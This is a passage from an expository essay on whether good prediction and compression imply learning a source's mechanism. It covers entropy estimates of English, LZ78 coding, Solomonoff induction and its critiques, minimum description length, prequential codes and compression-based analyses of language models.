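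Guess counts also discard information. A subject who is 95% sure of a letter and one who has only a slight preference for it both record a 1 if it is right. Thomas Cover and Roger King removed this problem in 1978 by having people gamble. The subjects divided their capital among the 27 symbols at odds of 27 for one. By Kelly's result, the growth of the capital is log₂ 27 minus the average log loss, so

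estimated entropy = log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂(final capital/starting capital).

Twelve subjects bet on 75 characters of *Jefferson the Virginian*. Their bets gave individual entropy estimates of 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character. At 1.29 bits, one dollar of play money would have grown to about 10⁷⁸ dollars. In a second experiment, two subjects bet on 220 characters of a popular psychology book, and their estimates were 1.26 and 1.30 bits per character.

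Cover and King combined the twelve subjects in two ways. The first averages their final capital and gives 1.34 bits per character, the figure that Tune reports. A fund that backed all twelve equally would have earned this average. Under the mixture bound, it could trail the best subject by at most log₂ 12 ÷ 75, or 0.05 bits per character, and it trailed by almost exactly that much because the best subject ended with far more capital than the others. The second method pools the subjects' forecasts afresh at each letter, which can beat every subject because different people are good at predicting different letters. It gives 1.25 bits per character, which Teahan and Cleary (1996), in *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, cite as Cover and King's result. The fund could not have done better than the best subject, since the probability it assigns to the whole text is an average of the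 subjects' probabilities and cannot exceed the highest.

Mahoney points out that gambling has its own bias, because people bet too much on unlikely outcomes, which makes the entropy estimate too high. The method is also tedious, and most subjects gave up when Ren and colleagues tried it online. Even so, the estimates from both methods are close to those from language models. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports an average loss of 2.56 nats, or 3.7 bits, per token, which is between 0.9 and 1.2 bits per character if a token has three to four characters.

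### Lempel-Ziv coding

The human forecasters already knew English, but LZ78, a compressor published by Jacob Ziv and Abraham Lempel in 1978, starts with no knowledge of its source and only builds a dictionary of phrases already seen in the data. It splits the data into phrases, each the shortest string not yet in the dictionary. Every new phrase is therefore an earlier phrase plus one symbol, so the encoder sends a pointer to the earlier phrase, followed by the symbol.

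If it rains on exactly every fourth day, a record with 0 for each dry day and 1 for each wet day is 000100010001… This splits into the phrases 0, 00, 1, 000, 10, 001, 0001, 00010 and so on. The fourth phrase is the second plus a 0, and the seventh is the fourth plus a 1. The phrases keep getting longer, so later pointers cover more days.

For any stationary ergodic source, the number of bits that LZ78 uses per symbol converges to the entropy rate, which is the entropy of the next symbol given the whole past. A source is stationary if its statistics don't change over time, and ergodic if one long enough sample reveals them all. Seroussi's lecture slides *LZ78* (2021) prove this by comparing LZ78 with an arbitrary forecaster that predicts from only the last k symbols. Consider the phrases of one particular length that follow the same k symbols. They are all different, so the forecaster's probabilities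 for them sum to at most 1. If there are c of them, the product of their probabilities is largest when each is 1/c, so the forecaster's loss on them is at least c log₂ c bits. Adding up these bounds for all such groups gives nearly C log₂ C bits, where C is the total number of phrases. LZ78 also uses about C log₂ C bits, since each of its C pointers takes about log₂ C. The difference between these two totals, per symbol, vanishes as the data grow. Forecasters with longer and longer memories approximate any stationary ergodic source, so LZ78 reaches its entropy rate too.

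This proof only counts distinct phrases and doesn't depend on how the source works. LZ78 contains no grammar, calendar or parameter that stands for anything in the source. Its dictionary carries information about the source, and the probabilities implied by its code lengths reflect the source's regularities, but the dictionary is a list of pieces of the data, like the stenographer's book. A predictor with unlimited data can therefore reach the lowest possible loss without representing the generating process as a reusable part. Any pressure to learn such parts must come from a limit on data or memory.

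### What limited data and memory change

LZ78 approaches the limit very slowly. After a year of the four-day cycle, it has stored 50 phrases and used 287 bits, only 9 fewer than the 296 that Ana's constant forecast would need. A forecaster who knew the cycle would have a total log loss of zero. Even after a century, LZ78 could still be using about 0.13 bits a day.

Jacquet and Szpankowski's *On the Limiting Distribution of Lempel Ziv'78 Redundancy for Memoryless Sources* proves that, for sources whose symbols are independent, the Lempel-Ziv '78 code's average excess over the entropy shrinks in proportion to 1/log n, where n is the number of symbols. Halving the excess requires squaring the number of symbols, for example from a million to a trillion. A code fitted to the right class of finite-memory sources has an excess proportional to (log n)/n, which is thousands of times smaller at a million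 symbols, apart from constants that depend on the source.

LZ78 also misses some regularities completely. Seroussi's example is the sequence that lists all binary strings in order: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on. A program of a few lines can print it, but LZ78 cannot compress it at all, since every string on the list becomes a new phrase. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because no forecaster with a fixed, finite memory can predict the sequence any better than fair coin tosses in the long run.

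The redundancy formula implies that finding structure helps a forecaster when data is limited. Suppose tomorrow's chance of rain depends only on how many of the last ten days were wet. One forecaster keeps a separate KT count for each of the 1,024 possible ten-day histories, and another keeps one for each of the 11 possible numbers of wet days. Both reach the entropy rate eventually, but over a century the first can lose up to about 3,700 bits to its unknown parameters, while the second can lose at most about 75. The second has found something true about the weather that the first has not. However, the saving comes from having fewer parameters, so any summary with equally few parameters that predicts as well would save as many bits, even if it described the mechanism wrongly.

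How much this matters depends on the data. *Information-computation trade-offs in non-linear transforms* describes a DNA classifier built on LZ78's phrases. It matched or beat DNABERT-2, a neural network with 117 million parameters, on 25 of 28 tasks, using about 1/400 of the training computation. On those tasks, the network's greater capacity to learn structure gave it little advantage over stored phrases.

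Memory sets a separate limit. LZ78's dictionary grows without end, in proportion to n/log n, and the convergence theorem relies on that growth. Practical versions cap the dictionary, often at 65,536 entries, and once it is full they freeze it or erase some or all of it. In the ten-day example, the first forecaster needs memory for 1,024 sets of counts and the second for 11. If the chance depended on the number of wet days in the last thirty, the first would need over a billion sets and the second 31.

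## Solomonoff's predictor and what its convergence theorem shows

A mixture is limited by the forecasters in it. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed the most ambitious mixture, which includes every forecaster a computer can run. Nobody can run this predictor, but its forecasts provably converge to the truth on any source that a program can simulate. Whether that supports premise 3 depends on exactly what converges.

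### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and halts. The programs run on a fixed universal machine U, which can imitate any other computer given a description of it. No program is the beginning of another, so the programs form a prefix code and obey the Kraft inequality. A century-long record of whether it rained each day takes 36,525 bits to write out, but if it rained every fourth day, a short program can print the record using a loop and the number of days. A record of 36,525 fair coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself.

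K depends on the machine, within limits. If U can run programs written for another machine V by using an interpreter of c bits, then K on U is at most K on V plus c. Because c is the same for every string, it hardly matters for very long strings, but for short ones it can be larger than K on V.

No program can compute K. Suppose a program of 10,000 bits could. With perhaps a thousand more bits of code, we could make it search through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. A program of about 11,000 bits would then print a string that no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. A computer can find upper bounds on K(x) by running all programs in parallel and recording the shortest that has printed x so far. But there is no general way to determine when to stop, because a shorter program that is still running may yet print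 x.

### A mixture over all programs

For prediction, let U read an endless string of fair coin tosses as its program and print its output from left to right without erasing anything. Solomonoff's M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. The tosses begin with a particular program of ℓ bits with probability 2^(−ℓ), so

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over the shortest inputs p that make U print x, leaving out any that merely extend another. A 20-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of a 30-bit one. After x, the predictor gives the next symbol a the probability M(xa)/M(x). Some inputs send the machine into a loop in which it prints nothing more, so these probabilities can sum to less than 1.

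The mixture includes random sources as well as fixed sequences. If we feed coin tosses to an arithmetic decoder that uses Ana's forecasts, it prints weather with a 25% chance of rain each day, because a random number falls in each interval with probability equal to the interval's width. The same trick works for any source μ whose probabilities a program can compute. Let K(μ) be the length of the shortest code that makes U turn the rest of its coin tosses into a sample from μ. The tosses begin with this code with probability 2^(−K(μ)), and if they do, the output begins with x with probability μ(x). Therefore

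M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x) for every x.

This property is called dominance. M gives μ a weight of 2^(−K(μ)), so by the earlier mixture bound, M's total log loss on any sequence is at most K(μ) bits more than μ's. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) also shows this. This bound means that M's total loss is at most a constant more than that of the KT rule, LZ78 or any language model. For a language model, the constant can be enormous because the program has to include the model's weights.

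### The convergence theorem

Suppose that μ did produce the data, a sequence of zeros and ones. M's expected extra log loss over the first n symbols is the sum, over those n steps, of the expected relative entropy between the true probabilities and M's forecast. This sum is at most K(μ) for every n, so the average extra loss per symbol is at most K(μ)/n. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) describes the same decline. LZ78's extra loss per symbol shrinks only like 1/log n.

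To get from log loss to errors in the forecast, take a single step at which the true chance of a 1 is a and M's forecast is b. In nats, the relative entropy is a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). Subtract 2(a − b)² from this and differentiate with respect to b, and the result is

(b − a) × (1/(b(1 − b)) − 4).

Since b(1 − b) is never more than ¼, the second factor is never negative. The difference therefore falls until b reaches a, where it is zero, and rises afterwards, so the relative entropy is at least 2(a − b)² nats. (If M gives a 0 less than 1 − b, the relative entropy is larger still.) One bit is ln 2 nats, so the squared error is at most (ln 2)/2 times the relative entropy in bits. Adding up all the steps gives

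expected total of (M's forecast − true chance)² ≤ (ln 2)/2 × K(μ).

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) state the bound with ln 2 instead of (ln 2)/2 because they count the error on both symbols.

For a source with a 1,000-bit program, M's total expected squared error is at most about 347 over an endless sequence. A forecast that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of errors at least that large is under 35,000. Because the total is finite, the errors shrink to zero with probability one, and M's forecasts converge to the true probabilities. If the source is deterministic, M's total log loss is at most 1,000 bits. Each time M assigns the actual symbol a probability below one half, the loss grows by more than one bit, so this happens fewer than 1,000 times.

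The theorem doesn't limit how late these errors can occur. For example, a program far shorter than 1,000 bits can print 0s for 10¹⁰⁰ days and then 1s forever, and M will assign a very low probability to the first 1.

### Programs that agree on the data

After any finite record, infinitely many programs remain in the mixture, and some of them will make errors later. In the town with the four-day cycle, for instance, one program prints the correct weather for a thousand years and then never prints rain again. The data eventually eliminate each such program, and the convergence theorem implies that their combined share of the weight shrinks to zero.

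Other programs print the same endless record by different means. One repeats the block 0001. Another simulates a small moon that circles the planet every four days and brings rain each time. Because both programs print the same record, the ratio of their weights never changes, however much weather is observed. If the first is 40 bits long and the second 60, the ratio stays at about a million to one in favour of the first, even if a moon really causes the rain. Young notes that a universal machine can also simulate another universal machine that simulates a third, so every program reappears in infinitely many forms.

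The convergence theorem is therefore about outputs. M comes to represent the source in the weakest of the three senses, because its forecasts match the true chances. The mixture contains a program that simulates the moon, but that program was there before the first day, along with every other computable mechanism, so its presence doesn't show that M has learned anything about the moon. The theorem also covers only histories that the source can produce. If somebody seeded the clouds and broke the cycle, the theorem would guarantee nothing about M's next forecast, whereas a person who knew about the moon would know what to expect.

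### The choice of machine

K(μ) depends on the choice of universal machine U, and Young points out that a poor enough choice makes the error bound arbitrarily large. For example, somebody could design a universal machine on which every program for the four-day cycle needs a million-bit preamble. The theorem would then guarantee only that the total squared error is at most 347,000, even though the cycle is one of the simplest sources.

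On a computable source, two versions of M built on different machines both converge to the truth and so to each other, which is why the choice of machine is usually said not to matter given enough data. Sterkenburg (2026) replies in *Solomonoff induction* that it matters whether the machines or the data are fixed first. The difference in complexity per symbol between two fixed machines goes to zero as the record grows. But if the record is fixed first, we can then choose two machines that give it complexities differing by any amount. Anyone with a single finite record is in the second situation. One could argue that some machines are more natural than others, but Sterkenburg suspects that this would amount to a substantive assumption about the data, which a universal method was supposed to avoid.

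Sterkenburg also doubts that the theorem supports Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. The proof requires every computable source to have positive weight, and simplicity affects only the size of the bound. Many other computable random sources can replace the fair coin and still give exactly the same family of predictors, although the weights then no longer correspond to program length in the same way. So the theorem gives no independent reason to think that short descriptions are true.

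### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam attacked Rudolf Carnap's attempt to set out formal rules for inductive reasoning. As Sterkenburg explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Putnam took Carnap to be looking for a universal learning machine and argued that there can't be one.

Every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. For any such predictor, we can construct a weather sequence that is dry on each day the predictor gives rain a chance above one half, and wet on every other day. The predictor never gives the actual weather a chance above one half, so it loses at least 365 bits a year forever. This sequence is computable because the predictor is, and a program that runs the predictor and applies the same rule forecasts the weather with zero loss. M avoids this failure only because no computer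 can run it.

Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's theory rigorous, showed how to weaken the requirement of computability. A program can approximate M(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer and adding up the weights of those that have printed x. M belongs to the class of sources that programs can approximate in this way and dominates every source in it, so it looks like a universal method that is almost computable.

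However, a forecast is a ratio of two such quantities, M(x1)/M(x), and when the approximations to both rise, the ratio can move either way. Sterkenburg proves that no program can approximate M's forecasts from below. If one could, we could show M wet days until the program established a chance of rain above one half, insert a dry day, and repeat this forever. This weather is computable, yet M would give every dry day a probability below one half, which contradicts the convergence theorem. At best, a program can output guesses that eventually settle, with no sign of when they have. If we accept such methods too, Putnam's original argument applies to the larger class. Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal prediction method.

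### Computable approximations

Solomonoff responded to the objection that M is uncomputable by treating M as a gold standard and approximating it, for example by limiting the length and running time of the programs. Sterkenburg cites a dilemma that Sven Neth raised for this defence in 2023. Defenders answer a separate objection, that M depends on the choice of universal machine, by pointing out that different versions of M converge. But two approximations need not converge to the same forecasts, even on a computable source, so defenders who rely on approximations can't also use convergence to answer the objection about machines.

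Calling a predictor an "approximation" to M also rules out very little. Sterkenburg notes that for any computable predictor, we can design a universal machine and choose limits that leave that predictor as the only program in the mixture. Ben's coin toss therefore counts as an approximation to M in this sense.

A defender can still reply that an approximation only has to work on the data that people meet. That seems right to me, but the approximation's success depends on how well its built-in assumptions fit those data, and the convergence theorem can't establish that. According to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), efficient sequence prediction would be possible if we could feasibly estimate a version of Kolmogorov complexity that limits the program's running time.

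### Networks as approximations

M is impossible to compute but easy to sample from, by feeding random bits to a universal machine. Grau-Moya and colleagues used this to train neural networks to predict the output of random programs. The programs were in a language with seven instructions, and each ran for up to 1,000 steps and produced at most 256 symbols. A network that minimised log loss perfectly on such data would match a version of M with the same limits. Their proof assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent this predictor and find it in training. They call the assumptions about the network unrealistic.

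In their experiments, larger networks generally had lower losses, and all of the networks beat a loose benchmark based on the lengths of the programs that generated the data. In a separate test, they trained networks on sources in which each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. The best possible predictor for these sources is known, and the largest transformer (the type of network behind most language models) matched it. Transformers trained on the random programs also did slightly better than chance on fifteen algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. But transformers did badly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length. Grau-Moya and colleagues also say they can't guarantee that any of their networks is universal.

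Language models learn from many documents, while M predicts one sequence. Joining the documents end to end would add information that isn't in them, such as the order somebody put them in. Young therefore puts weights on all universal machines and updates these weights after each document. The resulting predictors form the same class as Solomonoff's, and their average excess error falls to zero as the collection grows. The method is still an ideal that assumes unlimited computation.

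In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) make the stronger claim that training an ordinary language model can be interpreted as bringing it closer to M. They turn a trained model into a family of programs for a text x. Each program contains the arithmetic code for x under the model, the number of decoding steps and a random seed for continuing the text. The combined weight of these programs can't exceed M(x), since M counts all programs. Lower log loss shortens the code and so increases the combined weight.

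This proves less than the title suggests. The construction builds the model's weights into the universal machine, so they add nothing to program length. For a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, that leaves out 112 billion bits. The inequality would also hold for a family of programs built on Ben's coin toss. When Wan and Mei derive next-token forecasts from their programs, they get back the language model's own probabilities, rescaled, so whether these are close to M's forecasts remains open. Their experiments instead test which ten examples to put in a prompt. Examples the model had predicted with low confidence gave better accuracy than those it had predicted with high confidence. On a spam task, accuracy rose from 77% to 90% for one small model and by less than half a percentage point for a larger one.

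In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) object that a lower bound on M can rise without coming close to M. They add that log loss rewards a model for matching its training distribution and has no term that weights programs by length. They accept that a network could still learn to do something like Solomonoff's mixture, but argue that low loss alone doesn't show that it has.

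They also measured 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on sequences of digits generated by short programs. A mixture that gives the KT rule a weight of 10% can trail that rule by at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. After 24 symbols, the best model trailed the KT rule by 4.5 bits and the median model by 36.5. Over 256 symbols, the three closest models levelled off at 7 to 13 bits behind, while others kept falling further behind. In theory, M itself can trail the KT rule by as much as the length of a program for that rule, which could well exceed 13 bits. The three closest models are therefore compatible with a mixture of Solomonoff's kind, while those that kept falling behind look much less like one.

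In another experiment, Zenil and colleagues gave several methods the first 16 bits from each of 48 hidden rules and asked them to predict the next 64. A small transformer trained on those 16 bits got 54% right. A standard compression method also got 54%, with about one-eighth of the transformer's log loss, but it recovered the hidden rule in only 2% of cases. Methods that searched an explicit list of 11,250 rules did better, though the list included the right answer. Among these, giving all compatible rules equal weight got 75% right, and favouring short programs got 65%. The comparison is a weak test of neural networks because 16 bits is very little training data, but it is an example of better coding without better knowledge of the mechanism.

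Even a network that came very close to the ideal mixture on average could be far from it on a particular source. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose expected total log loss, on data drawn from the mixture, is within η bits of the minimum. Suppose η is 0.01 and some opening sequence has a probability of one in a million under the mixture. The predictor can copy the mixture everywhere except after that opening, where it assigns a probability of 1/2 to each of the next 10,000 binary symbols. This adds at most 10,000 bits to the loss on one in a million sequences, or at most 0.01 bits on average. But on a deterministic source that always begins with that opening, the predictor loses 10,000 bits on those symbols, while the exact mixture would lose only about 20 bits in total if the source had a weight of about one in a million.

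Li and Teng prove that the error cannot be much worse than this. For a source with weight w, the approximation adds an error of at most order η/w. Averaged over sources in proportion to their weights, the expected squared error rises by at most 0.7η. This is why a model can score well across a broad benchmark and still fail on rare tasks. Giving a rare family of tasks a share λ of the training data helps, because the bound on that family's average error then depends on η/λ, however rare the tasks were before.

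## Charging for the model: minimum description length

Premise 2, that compressing data requires exploiting its regularities, is true only if the decoder's size counts towards the total. Suppose a town's daily rain record over a century was as random as coin tosses, so that it takes 36,525 bits to write out. A programmer can store the record inside a decoder that prints it on receiving a single bit. The message is then one bit long, but the decoder contains no regularity and is useless for forecasting tomorrow's weather. The 36,525 bits have moved from the message to the decoder, so they need to be counted there. Compression contests also count the decoder's size.

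### Two-part codes

In 1978 Jorma Rissanen turned this condition into a method for choosing between models, the minimum description length (MDL) principle. As Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, its earliest version picks the model H that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the model and L(D|H) is the model's total log loss on the data D. For example, a polynomial with enough terms can pass exactly through any set of points, which makes the second part tiny, but stating all its coefficients makes the first part long.

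Suppose 250 of 1,000 days in a town were wet. It rained on half of the days after a wet day and on one in six of the days after a dry day. A forecaster could ignore the past or use the weather from the previous one, two or three days. The sender uses 3 bits to state how many previous days the forecaster uses, then 10 bits for each possible recent history to state the chance of rain after it. This is about the precision that Grünwald uses in a simple code for such models. The receiver already knows the weather just before the record begins.

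| Days remembered | Chances to state | Bits for the model | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 13 | 811.3 | 824.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 23 | 737.5 | 760.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 43 | 736.1 | 779.1 |
| 3 | 8 | 83 | 733.2 | 816.2 |

The last two rows assume that rain really depends only on the day before. A longer memory still lowers the loss slightly, by about 0.7 bits for each extra chance, because the extra chances fit coincidences in this record. Choosing by log loss alone would therefore always select the longest memory. The two-part code is shortest with a memory of one day, because each extra chance takes 10 bits to state and saves less than one. Ten bits is also more precision than 1,000 days of data can support. About ½ log₂ n, or 5 bits, is enough, the same amount the KT rule adds for each unknown chance.

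With only 48 days of weather in the same proportions, and 6 bits for each chance, the forecaster without a memory would give the shorter total description, at 47.9 bits against 50.4. Its model is false, since rain does depend on the day before. MDL doesn't depend on the shortest description being true, or on simple models being more likely to be true. Grünwald calls MDL a strategy, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false. When data are scarce, a simple model that is wrong often predicts better than a complex one whose parameters nobody can yet estimate. As the data grow, MDL selects more complex models. If the points lie near an exponential curve, which no polynomial matches exactly, it selects polynomials of increasing degree that come closer to the curve. Rissanen went further and rejected the assumption that a true distribution exists.

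The weak point of the method is L(H), because a model with a long description in one code can have a short one in another. With enough data, almost any fixed code for the models leads to the right choice among Markov chains (models like those in the table), but with little data the choice of code can decide the result. Rissanen's later versions avoid stating a model at all. They encode the data with one universal code for each class of models, and the penalty for a class depends on how many distinguishable distributions it contains. Two classes with the same number of parameters can therefore have different penalties. Grünwald describes two laws from psychology, Stevens' and Fechner's, that relate perceived brightness to light intensity. Each has two free parameters, but when researchers generated small samples from Fechner's law, Stevens' law fitted better in 67% of cases because it can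 fit more patterns. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) presents the modern theory as an extension of both Bayesian methods and methods that penalise complexity.

### Prequential codes

Encoding a neural network's weights, even to modest precision, can take far more bits than the data itself. Prequential coding, which dates from 1984, avoids sending the weights.

1. The sender and the receiver each create the same untrained network from the same random seed.
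2. The sender encodes the first batch of data with arithmetic coding, using the network's forecasts.
3. The receiver's network gives the same forecasts, so the receiver can decode the batch.
4. Both train their networks on the batch in exactly the same way. The weights remain identical, and the sender can encode the next batch.

A training-loss curve plots the average loss on each batch against the amount of data so far. The code length of a batch is its average loss times its number of tokens, which is the area of a strip under the curve. The total code length is therefore the area under the whole curve, provided that every batch is new when the network predicts it. Suppose the average losses on five batches of a million tokens each are 9, 5, 4, 3.6 and 3.4 bits per token. The total is 25 million bits. If the final network has an average loss of 3.4 bits per token on all five batches, it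 could encode them in 17 million bits. The other 8 million bits are needed because the network has to learn as it goes. If it has 10 million weights of 32 bits each, sending the weights themselves would take 320 million bits. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, interpret the 8-million-bit difference as the information about the data that the weights contain. Epiplexity, a more recent measure of structure, builds on this idea.

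The receiver also needs the training program. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) shows that the prequential length plus the length of this program is an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the data, up to an additive constant. The program is usually short, so it adds little to the total. Memorising a batch doesn't shorten the code for that batch, because the network has to predict the batch before training on it. It shortens the code for later batches only if something in the memorised batch recurs in them.

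Blier and Ollivier tested these codes on image labels. At the time, many researchers doubted that networks with millions of weights could compress anything once the weights were counted. The sender and receiver both have the images, so the sender transmits only each image's category. MNIST has 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small photographs in ten categories.

| Code | MNIST labels, thousands of bits | CIFAR-10 labels, thousands of bits |
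|---|---|---|
| Equal chance for every category | 199 | 166 |
| Weights at 32 bits each | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Weights after network compression | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Variational code | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential code | 4.1 | 45.3 |

The variational code encodes each weight only as precisely as the labels justify. Researchers designed it to give short descriptions, but on CIFAR-10 it took about twice as many bits as the prequential code. The network with the shortest variational code classified fewer than 70% of new photographs correctly, compared with 93% for the network with the shortest prequential code. In standard theory, the main kinds of code have nearly the same length, but the theory's assumptions don't hold for such networks.

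The experiments also show the difference between fitting data and compressing it. Other researchers had shown that image networks can reach 100% accuracy on training images with random labels. The counting argument behind the Kraft inequality implies that no code can shorten most sets of random labels by more than a few bits. When Blier and Ollivier trained a network on random MNIST labels to minimize the variational code length, it assigned every category equal probability, and its weights contained no information about the labels.

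Prequential codes also have a weakness, because a large network predicts badly at the start. On CIFAR-10, the best network's loss per label fell below that of random guessing after 1,000 photographs, but its total loss did not do so until 5,000.

### When a language model pays for itself

In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) works through the two-part code for a modern language model. Qwen3-0.6B has 600 million weights, which take up 600 MB at one byte each. With the model, 1 MB of news published a year after its release takes 0.80 bits per byte, or about 100 KB. With zstd, an ordinary compressor, the same news takes 2.47 bits per byte, or 309 KB. But a receiver without the model also needs the 600 MB of weights, which raises the model's total to about 4,801 bits per byte, compared with 8 for uncompressed text.

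The weights cost the same however much text one sends. If a longer file compresses at the same rates, the model breaks even when its savings on the text equal the size of its weights:

file size × (2.4707 − 0.8024) = 8 × 600 MB,

which gives about 2.88 GB. Qwen3-14B, a larger model in the same series, reached 0.60 bits per byte but has 14 GB of weights at the same precision. By the same calculation, it would overtake zstd at about 60 GB and its smaller relative only at about 530 GB. So the best model by this measure depends on how much data there is, as it did in the rain example.

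The calculation for a 1 MB file counts the model's entire size against that one file, so the loss there doesn't show that the model has learned nothing. On 10 TB of similar text, as in pretraining, the small model would save about 2 TB compared with zstd, or roughly 3,500 bytes for every byte of weights. A byte that only stored a piece of the text could not save that much unless the piece kept recurring, so most of the saving must come from something that applies repeatedly. That supports premise 2, but it doesn't establish premise 3, because spelling and common phrases also apply repeatedly.

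### From short descriptions to generalisation

A rule that is short compared with the data it fits will probably also work on new data, and a simple theorem makes this exact. Suppose somebody has m emails, drawn independently from the same source as future emails, each correctly marked as spam or not. Before looking at them, we fix a prefix code for spam-detection rules, in which rule h has length ℓ(h) bits. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that classifies all m emails correctly has an error rate on new emails of at most

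ε(h) = (ℓ(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m.

The proof starts with a single rule h whose error rate is above ε(h). The chance that h classifies all m emails correctly is at most (1 − ε(h))^m, which is at most e^(−mε(h)). By the choice of ε(h), this last bound equals δ × 2^(−ℓ(h)). The chance that at least one such rule classifies all m emails correctly is at most the sum of these bounds, which is at most δ by the Kraft inequality.

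With 10,000 emails and δ at 1%, a 100-bit rule that fits them all has an error rate of at most 0.74%, and a 1,000-bit rule at most 7%. If a rule lists the 10,000 answers, the bound is 69%, which is worse than the 50% error rate expected from tossing a coin. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent, which successive words in a text are not.

Bounds of this kind go back to a 1987 paper by Anselm Blumer and colleagues, who named them after Occam's razor. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann objected in 2020 that the proof depends on limiting the number of hypotheses the learner considers, not on their simplicity. The same number of very complex hypotheses would give the same bound. Herrmann therefore described an "Anti-Occam" algorithm that searches only the most complex hypotheses. It succeeds only if one of them fits the data, but Herrmann argued that Occam algorithms depend on a similar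 unstated assumption.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that an Occam algorithm needs no such assumption. Its length limit is never below the length of the true rule, so the true rule is always on its list. A learner can start with the shortest rules and raise the limit until one fits. It often can't start with the most complex rules instead, because a hypothesis can have endlessly many longer descriptions. Other restrictions can work only with prior knowledge. In their example, a learner considers only rules whose code numbers come from a formula involving Ramanujan primes. This succeeds if the learner somehow knows that the true rule is among them, but otherwise there is no reason to expect it to work.

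Even so, Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann that the theorem gives no reason to believe simple hypotheses. They see the preference for short rules as a practical way to organise a search. No learning method, including one that prefers simplicity, beats guessing when averaged over all possible target functions. They add that neural networks are biased towards simple functions and fail on most of the others, so the success of AI raises the question of why the data people care about are so simple.

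Herrmann seems right about the proof. It works for any code fixed in advance, including one that gives its shortest codewords to bizarre rules. But with such a code the bound is useful only if one of those rules happens to fit. If a rule with a short codeword fits a lot of data, that is good evidence that it will keep working on similar data, because few rules can have short codewords and a bad one would probably have failed. The theorem doesn't show that the rule describes the mechanism behind the data.

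### Solving puzzles by compressing them

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) uses description length as a training objective. Each puzzle in the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark has a few pairs of coloured grids, with a hidden rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the missing second grid of another pair. The paper's system, CompressARC, looks for a short program that prints the whole puzzle with some answer filled in. A program that applies one rule to every pair should be shorter than one that treats the last pair differently, so the shortest program should tend to print the right answer.

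Searching through all programs is infeasible, so Liao and Gu use a fixed template. It contains a network with 76,000 weights, a set of input numbers that starts as random noise, and corrections wherever the network's output differs from the known grids. The training loss estimates the bits needed to specify the input and the corrections. For each puzzle, they train a network from scratch on that puzzle alone for 2,000 steps, which takes about 20 minutes.

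With two guesses per puzzle, CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles. A conventional network trained only on the example pairs in each evaluation puzzle solved 0.75%. OpenAI's o3, which was trained on internet-scale data, scored 87.5% on a different set of ARC puzzles in 2024.

In one puzzle, dividing lines split each grid into boxes, and a box's colour depends on its direction from the centre. During training, 14 of the 18 groups of input numbers lost all their information. In the other four, Liao and Gu found the positions of the dividing lines and a table that links each direction to a colour. The same table applies to every pair of grids, so it is close to a reusable part in the sense of premise 3. In some repeat runs, one of these four groups also lost its information, and the system then usually missed the answer.

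However, the training loss leaves out the weights. Even at one bit each, they would take 76,000 bits, while the largest grid the benchmark allows takes about 3,000. Liao and Gu also say that they heavily engineered the network. For example, they built in the assumption that rotating a puzzle or swapping its colours doesn't change how likely it is. So the results show that short descriptions can pick out the right rule within a carefully designed network, but not that description length alone can do it.

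### Common patterns before rare facts

In *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat the training of an ordinary language model as a two-part code, with the model as the first part and the text encoded with it as the second. They start from Kolmogorov's structure function, which gives the shortest possible second part for each limit on the size of the first. A small model saves the most bits by storing patterns that occur in nearly every sentence, such as grammar. A larger model also has room for common facts, then rarer ones. Beyond that, extra capacity can only memorise noise, such as which of several phrasings a writer happened to use.

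One mathematical model of text has a grammar with a fixed number of parameters and an endless supply of facts, a few of which are far more common than the rest. The excess loss from not knowing the grammar shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of sentences. The excess loss from not knowing the facts shrinks more slowly. If the frequency of the i-th most common fact is proportional to i^(−1.2), it falls in proportion to N^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as much text.

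Pan and colleagues tested this on profiles of 400,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birth date and an employer. Some people appeared far more often than others. They trained models with 3.4 to 253 million parameters on four passes through the text, which was 1.45 billion tokens long. Early in training, the loss fell for common and rare people alike, which they attribute to the models learning the sentence patterns. After that, it fell first for the people who appeared most often. When everyone appeared equally often, accuracy on most attributes stayed near zero until the models reached a critical size, and then rose sharply.

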